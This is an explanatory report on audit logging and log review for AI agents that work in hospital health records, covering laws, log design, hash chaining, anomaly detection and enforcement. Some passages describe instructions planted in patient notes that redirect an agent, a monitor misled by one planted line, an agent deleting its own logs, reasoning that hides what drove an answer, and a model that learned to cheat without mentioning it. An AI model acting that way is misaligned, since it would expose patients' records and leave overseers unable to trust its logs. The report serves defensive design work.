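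In the European Union, the European Health Data Space regulation will require EHR systems to log who accessed which categories of data and when. Patients will also have a right to see who has accessed their data. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and organizations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. But an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates.

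| Law | Logging duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA security rule | Record and examine activity | In force |
| Proposed revision of that rule | Record and identify activity | Final rule planned for July 2027 |
| European Health Data Space regulation | Log who accessed which categories of data, and when | Applies to EHR systems from March 26, 2029, for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 26, 2031, for test results, imaging and discharge reports |
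| EU AI Act | Log events automatically in high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to those built into products |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and many AI systems that count as medical devices. An agent that only drafts summaries for a doctor to correct may fall outside this category. None of these laws sets out what a log entry for an AI agent should contain, so a hospital that wants to be able to explain an agent's actions has to record more than the law requires.

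### What to add for an agent

Suppose the agent is drafting a discharge summary for a man who has had a hip replacement, and it opens a cardiologist's letter from 2024. A surgeon's note from this stay mentions the letter, so the agent has a good reason to read it. An ordinary log row would show the access but not the reason. The table compares that row with a fuller entry.

| Detail | Plain EHR row | Entry for the agent |
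|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Discharge-summary agent | Discharge-summary agent, configuration 14, model release 3.2 |
| Who authorized it | | Ward doctor 118 |
| Patient | 20417 | 20417 |
| Task | | 88231, discharge summary, for treatment |
| Action | Chart review notes | Read, using the notes tool |
| Arguments | | Patient 20417, note 5523 |
| Permission decision | | Allowed under rule set 9, as the first of five older notes |
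| Data returned | | Note 5523, version 2 |
| Text the model had in front of it | | Instructions version 14, the doctor's request, notes 9911 to 9917 |
| Model's stated reason | | "Checking the heart condition mentioned in note 9917" (unverified) |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 2:10:07 p.m. | November 12, 2026, 2:10:07 p.m. |
| Position in the log | | Entry 40213, with a code computed from entry 40212 |

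The version numbers help the hospital trace a fault that affects many patients. If the hospital found a fault like Duke's dosing error after six months of use, it would need to know which summaries came from the faulty version. The configuration number should change whenever anyone edits the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to put such instructions under change control, with version numbers and a way to restore earlier versions.

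The arguments and the returned data show what the agent requested and what it received, which may differ. If a software error causes a request for one patient's notes to return another's, only the returned data will show the mistake. The note's version number is also needed because a doctor may later correct the note, and a reviewer needs to see the version the agent read.

The most useful addition is probably the text that prompted the step. Software can't identify the exact sentence, but it can record everything in the model's context at the time, as in the table. A reviewer can then open the seven notes and find the surgeon's mention of the letter, or a planted instruction to open the letter if one of the notes contained that instead.

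A log of this kind takes up little space if it refers to notes by number instead of copying them. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, an entry for an action averaged 711 bytes, and an entry for the data an agent received averaged 421 bytes. At 162 tool calls a day, the discharge-summary agent would produce about 67 megabytes a year. Writing an entry took tens of microseconds, so logging wouldn't noticeably slow the agent.

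### Labeling the draft

The audit log is for privacy and security staff, so the patient's next doctor won't see it. She can learn that an AI helped write the summary only if the summary says so. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out a standard way to do this. The current version requires a label on anything in the record that an AI produced or changed, even in part. A hospital can also attach a fuller history that identifies the AI system, its version, the prompt and any human reviewer. The history is optional, so its absence doesn't mean a person wrote the text.

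A small German rollout suggests that the labels are practical. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a system that turns dictation into suggested record entries for a doctor to approve, used in two practices with about ten doctors. Malte Sussdorff, who built it, said adding the labels took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. He is now adding an "AI assisted" mark next to each affected field, which a doctor can click to see the history.

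The guide doesn't yet cover chains of AI models, such as one that transcribes speech and another that extracts facts from the transcript. Sussdorff's team handles this by saving the transcript separately with its own history. When a hospital's discharge-summary agent uses an answer from a pharmacy agent, the hospital could save that answer the same way. A reviewer could then see which agent made a mistake.

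### Making changes to the log visible

An intruder or a dishonest administrator may try to alter the log to hide what happened. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

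hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the method of calculating it. Real systems typically use SHA-256 for H, but a toy version is easier to follow. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of the note that the agent read, and keeps the last three digits.

Suppose a faulty rule let the agent read note 3302, which belongs to a patient on another ward. Someone later changes the note number in the log entry to 9915 to hide this.

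| Entry | Note the agent read | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9916 | 916 | 916 |
| 2 | 3302, changed to 9915 | 7 × 916 + 3302 = 9714, so 714 | 7 × 916 + 9915 = 16327, so 327 |
| 3 | 9917 | 7 × 714 + 9917 = 14915, so 915 | 7 × 327 + 9917 = 12206, so 206 |

If the culprit changes only the note number, the stored hash of 714 no longer matches the entry. If he also replaces 714 with 327, entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every later hash, which is easy for anyone who can rewrite the whole log. The hospital should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system that the log's administrators can't change. The copied hash would still be 915, while the altered log would end in 206. The copy also shows whether someone has deleted the most recent entries, since the shortened chain would still be valid.

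The toy method is easy to cheat because note 4302 gives the same hash as note 3302. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a hash-chained log for AI agents detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, though the test used artificial data.

Chaining can't reveal an event that the software never logged, such as an agent reaching patient data through an unmonitored route. Shah and Kathrotia consider this an unsolved problem, along with attackers flooding the log with events.

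### Keeping the agent away from its log

The agent must not be able to write to its own log. An agent that can delete entries may do so if someone asks it to tidy up, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario about firewall logs. HL7 advises that servers generally refuse anyone's request to change or delete audit entries.

Letting the agent only add log entries would also be risky. A planted instruction could make it log a false explanation or hide a real access among thousands of invented ones. Even without an attacker, the model might misreport what it read. The software around the model should therefore log each tool call as it passes through, and the EHR should write its own entries.

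That software also shouldn't rely on what a piece of text says about its own source. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a monitor judged the source of some text partly by such claims. One planted line kept it from flagging most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each piece of data to the tool call that had fetched it. In a hospital, the log should record a fax as a fax, even if its text includes "verified by the ward pharmacist."

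### Shortened, retried and rolled-back sessions

A complete log of tool calls may not explain a mistake. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures of long-running agents happen between tool calls, when software moves text into the model's working context, shortens it, saves it to memory or restores an earlier version. They propose logging each of these steps.

When software shortens the text of a long session, it may drop an instruction such as "copy doses word for word." A reviewer who sees only the tool calls can't tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or no longer had it. The log should therefore identify the full text as it was before each shortening and list the instructions that remained afterward.

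A similar problem arises when software merges an agent's saved notes, because the merged note may keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. For example, "the patient's sister thinks he is allergic to penicillin; confirm before use" might become "allergic to penicillin." Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Each saved note should keep a link to its source.

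Each attempt at an action needs its own log entry, because a retry can otherwise hide how many times the action happened. Suppose the agent saves a draft to the EHR, the connection fails, and the software restarts from an earlier point and saves the draft again. If the software discards the text from the first attempt, the transcript will show one save while the EHR has two.

Rolling back an agent restores an earlier state after an error, but it can remove the mistake from the transcript without removing its effects. To save time, the server that runs a model often stores its calculations on text it has already processed in a KV cache. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, leftover calculations from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Clearing the cache fixed every case. If an agent opened the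 wrong patient's note and was then rolled back, details from the note could still influence its draft. The log must also keep the record of the original access, because a rollback doesn't undo a privacy violation.

To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 short sequences of agent steps, half with a deliberate fault:

| What the log recorded | Faulty runs it detected | Fault-free runs it flagged | Faulty runs in which it located the cause |
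|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard software tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every movement of text | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The gap is so large partly because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, many of which a log of tool calls can't show. They haven't tried the system on agents in everyday use, where the faults would probably be more varied. Still, a hospital's audit log is essentially a log of tool calls, so the first row is a warning against relying on such a log alone.

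The discharge-summary agent can avoid most of these problems because its task is short. If each draft starts in a new process with no saved memory, the software rarely needs to shorten anything. When a draft fails, the software can start a new process instead of rolling back, and log the failed attempt under the same task number. An agent that works for hours on a hundred patients' records would need the fuller log.

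### The model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a hospital can save that reasoning. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide requires this where the system supports it. Each log entry must also show the action, what triggered it and the data involved, in enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct events.

Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out what drove the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a professor favored option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the models typically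 argued for the hinted answer as if they had reached it on their own.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. But an instruction planted in a patient's chart is similar to a hint. An agent that follows the instruction might write that it opened another patient's record "to check for a family history of heart disease," and a reviewer who trusted that explanation would miss the attack.

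An agent's reasoning can also expose misbehavior that its actions alone don't reveal. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, studied a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks. An automated monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

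The two results are compatible. Signs of a problem in the reasoning are a good reason to investigate, but their absence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The hospital should log the reasoning as text the model wrote and label it unverified, as in the sample entry. A reviewer can then compare it with the model's input. If the agent claims to be following up note 9917 and that note doesn't mention a heart condition, something else led it to the letter.

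Explanations a model gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude's claim that it had inferred permission may have been true, but the model produced it only when asked. Reasoning saved at the time at least shows what the model wrote before it acted.

### The log as a second store of patient data

The more the log contains, the more harm it can do if it leaks. Suppose the hospital saved the full text of everything the discharge-summary agent read. After a year, the log would hold the notes of about 2,190 patients, in a place where the EHR's checks on role, patient and purpose don't apply. Security and privacy staff would read it, and most of them have no treatment relationship with any of these patients. If a patient later blocked access to part of his record, the log would still have a copy.

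The best protection is to leave the text in the EHR and log only the note's number, version and hash. A reviewer who needs the text can open the note in the EHR, which logs that access too. The hash shows whether the note has changed since the agent read it.

Hashing a patient's number does not hide it. The hospital has only 400,000 patient numbers, so anyone who stole the log could hash all of them within seconds and match the results against the log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret that the thief wouldn't have. The hospital's main audit log still needs real patient numbers so that the hospital can tell patients who has opened their records. Keyed hashes are more useful in copies that go to other people, such as a supplier's engineers investigating a fault.

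Some text exists only in the record of the agent's work, including the doctor's request, the model's reasoning and drafts the doctor rejected. All of these can contain medical details. Even the arguments of a tool call can be revealing, since anyone who sees a search for "HIV test" learns something about the patient. The hospital should encrypt this material, store it apart from the main log and delete it after a fixed period. If the log's hash chain was built from hashes of the text, the hospital can delete the text without breaking the chain.

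Logs can leak credentials as well as medical details, so IHE advises against logging whole OAuth tokens. When the system can't read a token's ID, it should log no more than the last 32 characters, which are enough to link entries for requests that used the same token.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to log all data they send to external AI services. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, that company may also keep its own record of the prompts. The hospital can decide how long to keep its own copy, but how long the company keeps its copy depends on the contract, which should state what the company stores, who can read it and when it will be deleted.

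## Reviewing the log for misuse

Even a complete log protects people only if someone reads it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2021), part of HIPAA's security rule, requires hospitals to "regularly review records of information system activity," including audit logs. It doesn't define "regularly" or set a minimum number of entries to review, so hospitals have a lot of freedom to decide how often and how closely to look.

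The pending revision of the rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025), would reduce that freedom by requiring hospitals to set how often they review their logs and to document each review. The reviews would cover activity by "persons and technology assets." The proposed definition of a technology asset includes software, so an AI agent's activity would probably be included.

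### How hospitals usually review their logs

Most reviews start with a complaint, a famous patient or a suspicious match between a patient and an employee. *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2013) has the best figures, though they are old. In its survey, 95% of American hospitals said they analyzed their audit logs, but only 46% did so monthly, and 26% did so as needed. All eight hospitals that inspectors visited used the logs mainly to protect privacy, for example by checking who had opened the record of a celebrity, a relative or a colleague. Hospitals complained of too little staff and training, and some couldn't interpret the data.

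Software looks for suspicious accesses by comparing the hospital's data on the employee and the patient. It flags an access if the two share a surname, live near each other or work in the same department. *Securing EMR data with access monitoring* (Imprivata, 2015) points out that a compliance officer has to investigate each flag by hand, and that most of the flagged accesses turn out to be appropriate. For example, a nurse called Smith will often treat patients called Smith. The rules also miss cases that nobody anticipated, such as a man looking up his former girlfriend. Imprivata argues that hospitals effectively monitor less than 1% of accesses, though it sells software to monitor the rest.

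*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested rules of this kind on 8 million accesses from one week. Some flags appeared more often than the researchers had calculated, possibly because staff seek out the records of people they know, or just because hospital employees get their own care where they work. Five simple clinical reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses, and other good reasons may explain more. Software could check for such reasons so that compliance officers don't have to do it by hand.

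### Finding a reason for each access

Explanation-based auditing reverses the usual approach by using software to look for a good reason for every access. The compliance officer then reviews only the accesses the software can't explain. Fabbri and LeFevre developed the method at the University of Michigan, partly so that patients could see in their own logs why each person had opened their record.

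An EHR stores its data in linked tables, such as one for appointments and another for drug orders. Fabbri and LeFevre define an explanation as a path through these tables that starts with the patient in a log entry and ends with the user in the same entry. To explain why Dr. Dave opened Alice's record, the software works through these steps:

1. It takes the patient's name, Alice, from the log entry.
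2. It finds Alice in the appointments table.
3. It reads the name of the doctor in that row.
4. It compares this name with the user in the log entry.

If the names match, the software reports that Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave. As a database query, the test has two conditions:

log.patient = appointment.patient, and appointment.doctor = log.user

The second condition is essential because an appointment with a different doctor may explain why somebody opened Alice's record, but not why Dr. Dave did.

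The same query works for every patient and doctor, so Fabbri and LeFevre call it a template. Their software can also find templates by itself. It builds paths one link at a time and drops any path that accounts for less than 1% of the log. From six days of data it found 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to read and approve.

Many explanations depend on facts that the EHR doesn't hold, such as which nurses work with a given doctor, so the software infers who works together from the records they open. If n people opened a patient's record, that record adds 1/n² to the score of each pair among them, so records that fewer people opened count for more. Suppose two users both opened one record that three people opened in total and another that only the two of them opened. Their score is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A clustering program then groups users with high mutual scores.

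In Michigan, this produced 33 main groups. One was clearly cancer center staff. Another was psychiatric care, and included medical students on a psychiatric rotation that week. A list of departments would not have shown this, because the hospital files all medical students under one code.

### What the 94% figure counts

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week's log of about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to 124,000 patients' records. They formed the groups from the first six days and could then explain over 94% of the accesses on the seventh.

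That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most entries in the log are repeats. The software counts an access as explained if the same user has opened the same record before. If a nurse opens her neighbor's chart on Monday and again on Tuesday, Monday's access serves as the explanation for Tuesday's. The results for first accesses are a better guide to how well the method separates good reasons from bad ones:

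| Accesses tested | Reasons available to the software | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses | 90% |
| All, on day seven | The same, plus inferred groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses | Appointments, visits and documents | 11% |
| First accesses, on day seven | The same, plus lab, drug and imaging records | 34% |
| First accesses, on day seven | All of these records, plus inferred groups | 73% |

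The software can also find an innocent reason for an access that had none. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre created a fake log of the same size by pairing users with patients at random. With the main groups and the smaller set of records, about 93% of the accesses that the software explained were real. Adding lab, drug and imaging records let it explain more of the real log, but the share fell to 66%, or about one random pair for every two real accesses.

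Random pairs are also easier to catch than real snooping. A nurse who is curious about a colleague may well work in the department that is treating him, and her group would then explain the access. The test measures how often the method accepts a meaningless access, but real misuse probably goes undetected more often.

A 94% success rate still leaves 240,000 of the 4 million weekly entries to review. At one minute each, that would take 4,000 hours a week, or about 100 full-time staff. Most of these entries are probably legitimate. Accesses by nurses who place intravenous lines all over the hospital were among the hardest to explain, because the data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient. Better data can shorten the list, and *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2013) later added patients' diagnoses for this purpose.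 A hospital can also start with unexplained accesses that match a rule, such as one that flags shared surnames.

### Anomaly detection and rare events

Anomaly detection looks for users who behave differently from their peers. A typical system tracks how many records a nurse opens, at what hours and on which wards, and compares her with colleagues who open similar records. It raises an alert if she is far enough from the group's average. A surgical nurse who opened 40 maternity records in a week would stand out. But Fabbri and LeFevre point out that scoring a user's overall behavior is a poor way to find someone who behaves well apart from a single improper access, and that the score doesn't show a reviewer what the user did wrong.

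The greater difficulty is that misuse is rare. Suppose a hospital has 1 million accesses, of which 1 in 10,000 is improper. Its software detects 90% of the improper ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Proper | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are correct, although the software sounds accurate. If b is the share of accesses that are improper, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are correct is:

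db / (db + f(1 − b))

When misuse is very rare, the false alarm rate (f) affects the share of alerts that are correct far more than the detection rate (d) does. Perfect detection would still leave the reviewer with 100 real cases among 10,099 alerts. If the software instead kept its 90% detection rate and cut its false alarm rate to 0.01%, about half of the alerts would be correct. These rates are invented, and a hospital can't easily measure its own, because it only knows about the misuse it has found.

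Published tests of anomaly detection usually avoid this problem by including much more misuse than a hospital would see. They report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of improper accesses that the software detects. On simulated logs, Yeng and colleagues got the best precision (65.5%) from one algorithm and the best recall (97.7%) from another. Three algorithms reached 99.8% precision when classifying accesses as malicious or non-malicious. But simulated logs contain only the kinds of misuse that their designers imagined.

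*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) compares two ways to detect misuse of records shared between hospitals and clinics. The data were about 1,000 simulated sessions, 200 of them improper, involving eight fictional providers. The first method used simple rules to flag signs of misuse, such as access more than 14 days after discharge or by a provider without a referral. The second used Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats the sessions isolated in the fewest splits as unusual.

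The rules caught about 48% of the improper sessions. Isolation Forest raised 79% fewer alerts than the rules, and over 90% of its alerts were correct, but it missed about 91% of the improper sessions. Hoang also ran a smaller test, but its results are unusable because the rules' recall is 100% in the abstract and 0% in the results section.

The high precision depends on one session in five being improper. Isolation Forest caught about 18 of the 200 improper sessions and wrongly flagged at most about two of the 800 proper ones, a false alarm rate of up to 0.25%. At the same rates, the hospital with 1 million accesses would catch nine of its 100 improper ones and wrongly flag up to 2,500 proper ones. Hoang suggests that organizations set a precision target, such as 60%, but neither method would come close if misuse were as rare as in the hospital example.

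Hoang's more practical suggestion is to use rules to find suspicious sessions and Isolation Forest to decide which ones to review first. The software can also show which facts raised a session's score. In one simulated case, a nurse opened a record at 2:15 a.m., 18 days after the patient's discharge, at a provider other than the patient's usual one. A reviewer can judge a session much faster with those details than with only a score.

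### Matching an agent's log to its tasks

Peer comparison doesn't work well for AI agents. The discharge-summary agent would look abnormal every day compared with the ward's doctors because of its speed. Copies of the agent on other wards are a poor comparison too, since they may all share a fault. If 20 wards had such an agent, their tool calls would also add 3,240 log entries a day for somebody to read.

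The hospital has something better than a comparison, however. Explanation-based auditing has to work out afterwards why a nurse opened a record, whereas an agent's reason exists before it starts, in the form of a numbered task. The hospital can therefore reconcile the log, much as an accountant matches payments to invoices. An entry passes if it meets four conditions:

1. Its task exists and was open at the time.
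2. The patient is the one named in the task.
3. The agent's role permits the action, and this type of task needs the information.
4. The task's running totals are within their limits, such as five older notes.

The reviewer has to read only the entries under the agent's name that fail the check. On a day when everything worked, there are none to read.

Suppose that on November 12, six patients go home and the EHR logs 164 successful accesses by the agent:

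| Task | Entries | Passed | Failed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88231 | 31 | 31 | 0 | |
| 88232 | 24 | 24 | 0 | |
| 88233 | 22 | 22 | 0 | |
| 88234 | 35 | 34 | 1 | Sixth older note |
| 88235 | 27 | 27 | 0 | |
| 88236 | 23 | 23 | 0 | |
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | No task number |
| Total | 164 | 161 | 3 | |

The reviewer has three entries to read. For task 88234, she finds that the agent's software restarted halfway through the draft and reset its count of older notes to zero. The patient lost little privacy, but the same fault could affect every ward that uses the agent. The two entries without a task number are more worrying because they date from 9:40 p.m., more than three hours after the agent's working day ended, and the agent's software has no record of them. Somebody may have stolen the agent's key. The EHR should have refused both requests, so the hospital also has to find out why it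 didn't.

These four conditions largely repeat what the EHR checks before it allows a request, which is useful because the first check can fail. But if both checks read the same faulty settings, they will make the same mistake. The reconciliation program should therefore be separate from the EHR's access rules and take its facts from the original sources, including the approved permission table and the ward's admissions. *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* proposes a related check for ordinary hospital logs, in which programs on a shared ledger compare audit trails with access policies. It describes this kind of check as little studied.

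Reconciliation mostly avoids the base-rate problem because it checks whether an entry breaks a rule instead of estimating how suspicious it looks. Opening a sixth older note, for example, is a violation however rarely it happens. Bad data can still cause false alarms, such as when an admission is recorded late or two clocks are out of sync. The Finnish study couldn't confirm about 2% of staff entries. If 2% of the agent's entries failed because of bad data, the ward would have three false alarms a day. One person could check those and correct the data.

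### Misuse within a task

Reconciliation can detect access outside the agent's scope but not misuse within it. Suppose a doctor is curious about a colleague who is a patient on her ward. She marks him as ready for discharge, asks the agent for a summary, reads it and deletes it. The agent's 27 tool calls all pass because each has an open task, the right patient and a permitted category. An agent's calls would also pass if it followed a planted instruction to copy an irrelevant HIV result from the current stay into the draft.

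To catch the doctor, the hospital can check whether each discharge task led to a signed summary and the patient going home, usually within a day or two. A task without a discharge isn't proof of misuse, because patients sometimes get worse at the last minute, but there should be few enough of these tasks to review individually. Because the doctor is a member of staff, the hospital can also use explanation-based auditing to test whether she had a reason to ask about this patient. It should audit her request rather than the agent's 27 calls, which only show that the agent did as she asked.

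Misuse that affects only the content of a draft is harder to find, because someone has to compare the draft with the notes behind it. A reviewer could closely read five of the roughly 42 drafts the ward produces each week. If 1% of drafts contained something improper and she always recognized it, she would have only a 5% chance of seeing a case in a given week, but about a 93% chance of seeing at least one within a year. Reviewing a sample this size would therefore probably catch a persistent fault but miss a single incident.

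A hospital can also compare the agent's current behavior with its past behavior. If a draft that normally takes 27 calls takes 90, the patient may have had a complicated stay or the agent may have been following a planted instruction. The comparison has to start over whenever someone changes the agent's model or instructions, because the old pattern may no longer apply.

### Reviewing at once or the next day

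Most hospital review happens days or weeks after the access, which is often too late to limit the harm. The delay matters more with an agent than with a person. A thief who used an agent's key from 6 p.m. until a reviewer arrived at 8 a.m. could make 33,600 tool calls at 40 a minute. If software checked each entry as the EHR wrote it and disabled the key after three calls without a valid task, the thief would get at most a few responses.

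The proposed revision of HIPAA's security rule would push hospitals to review logs faster. Hospitals would need technology that monitors all activity in relevant systems in real time, identifies signs of unauthorized activity and alerts staff, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025).

Immediate review has its own drawbacks. A program that reacts within seconds has less information, because a nurse may not yet have recorded an admission and the agent's log may arrive late. Someone also has to be available to respond to alerts at night. Automatically cutting off a doctor because of a false alarm could harm a patient. A warning carries less risk and may discourage snooping. If software stops the discharge-summary agent by mistake, the doctor only has to write the summary herself or wait, so the hospital can let software stop the agent without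 asking anyone.

The discharge-summary agent needs both kinds of review:

| Check | When | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or closed task number | Immediately | Software disables the agent's key |
| Patient other than the task's | Immediately | Software stops the task and alerts the security team |
| More calls than any normal draft needs | Immediately | Software pauses the task until someone looks at it |
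| Entries that appear in only one of the two logs | Next day | A reviewer looks for a stolen key or a logging fault |
| Tasks without a discharge | After two days | A reviewer asks the doctor who created the task |
| Sample of drafts | Weekly | A clinician compares each draft with its sources |

The next-day review should cover the whole day's log again, including entries that passed immediately. Some only become suspicious later, for instance when an administrator corrects an admission record to show that the patient was never on the ward.

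### AI log reviewers

A language model could check the alerts that people don't have time for. It can read the log, the shift plan and the patient's appointments together, and explain in plain language why an access looks suspicious. Software companies and researchers are building such tools for businesses in general. *AI-Driven IRM* (2025), for example, describes an insider-risk system that monitors logins, file access and workplace messages, and uses language models to detect threats. It also classifies files that contain health information.

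The main argument for AI reviewers is that they don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, an automated reviewer caught far more of the dangerous requests than human testers did. Even an imperfect reviewer could help with the base-rate problem. Suppose it read the 10,089 alerts from the earlier example, passed on 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms. A person would then have 581 alerts to read, of which 81 would be real, or 14%, up from less than 1%. The reviewer would also dismiss nine real cases, bringing the total missed to 19 out of 100.

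This calculation assumes that the AI reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the software that raised the alerts. If both rely on an incorrect shift plan, the reviewer will dismiss few of the resulting false alarms. The coding experiment is also only indirect evidence, because a dangerous command is often recognizable from its text, while a nurse's improper access to her neighbor's chart can look identical to a proper one. If the log doesn't record that the patient is her neighbor, a model can't infer it from the log.

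An AI reviewer can also be manipulated. The agent writes the search terms and stated reasons in its log, possibly under the influence of a planted instruction. That text could mislead the reviewer too, as happened to the monitor that Shah and Kathrotia describe. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent may be especially likely to accept the agent's reasoning. The hospital can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only facts that the EHR and other software recorded, at least for its first judgment.

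For the discharge-summary agent, ordinary code should do the reconciliation, because text in a note can't change how it works. A model is more useful for checking drafts. It could compare all 42 of a week's drafts with their sources, and a clinician could read the ones it flags and a few it doesn't. The model may also rank failed entries and summarize what it finds, but a person should decide whether to close each entry. The hospital can test whether the model is worth using by mixing 50 invented improper accesses into a month of alerts and counting how many it dismisses.

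An AI reviewer would also need access to more patients' information than almost anyone else in the hospital. The discharge-summary agent can open one record at a time, but the reviewer would see details from every ward's alerts. It therefore needs its own identity, a read-only role, and a log that a different reviewer checks.

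## Responding to misuse

When a hospital confirms that an employee opened a record without good reason, it can warn, discipline or dismiss them. This also deters colleagues from doing the same, and hospitals that let staff open most records depend on that deterrence. An AI agent needs a different response because it has nothing to lose and may not retain a warning.

### How deterrence works on staff

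Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people weigh the benefits of breaking a rule against the likely punishment, and that punishment deters them most when it is severe, certain and swift. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) surveyed 303 staff at a large Taiwanese hospital. Those who thought punishment more certain or more severe reported a stronger intention to follow the privacy policy. Stated intentions are weak evidence about behavior, because few people admit in a survey that they plan to break the rules.

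*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical center. It followed 444 employees whom the center's monitoring system had flagged between January and July 2018 for opening records without permission. The center emailed 219 of them on the night of the access to say that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no warning.

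Only four of the 219 employees who got the short email (2%) improperly accessed a record again by the end of July, compared with 90 of the 225 who did not get it (40%). Those 90 made 326 further improper accesses, 313 of them to the same patient's record as before.

The effect is so large that it is probably real, but the study has several weaknesses. It covers only one center, and it is labeled nonrandomized although it describes choosing the recipients at random. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. The methods section also contains a stray sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs, which suggests careless editing.

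The center also withheld all discipline until the trial ended, so the result shows how staff respond when they learn that someone has noticed their offense, but not how much punishment would add. It also does not show how well logging deters a first offense, because everyone in the trial had already committed one.

### What regulators have penalized

Regulators also try to deter hospitals from neglecting their controls. HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023) describes 23 security guards in an emergency department who used their own logins to open patients' records without a job-related reason. The hospital paid $240,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. In its announcement, HHS stressed that staff should be able to open only what their jobs require, but didn't mention log review.

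HHS (2025) found that BayCare, a Florida health system, had failed to review its system activity logs regularly. According to HHS, a stranger had contacted a former patient and had photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. The login used belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a doctor's practice that shared access to BayCare's EHR. BayCare paid $800,000 without admitting liability, and under the *Resolution Agreement* it must now tell HHS whenever it sanctions an employee for breaking its revised policies.

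The Dutch data protection authority has been more specific about how much review is enough. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019) fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 for inadequate log review and for letting staff log in with only a password. The case began with a famous patient, whose record had been opened by 197 employees, according to the hospital's own investigation. The hospital first found that 100 of them had opened it improperly, then corrected that number to 85.

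From January to October 2018, the hospital checked the famous patient's log on its own initiative and six other logs at the request of patients and staff. It planned to check the logs of six randomly chosen patients each year from then on. It argued that more checks would be too laborious, since the first stages of each took about eight hours and a full check took two to three times as long. The regulator considered six checks far too few for a hospital with 28,500 admissions a year, but accepted the hospital's plan to review all emergency overrides every week.

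Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital* now lists the fine as €350,000, after a court reduced it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020) imposed a €440,000 fine on a second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, for the same two failings. American penalties can be much larger. McGuireWoods' *OCR Continues Holding Healthcare Entities Accountable for Protected Health Information Breaches* reports that Montefiore, in New York, paid $4.75 million after an employee sold patients' data to identity thieves. HHS found that Montefiore, too, had failed to review its logs regularly.

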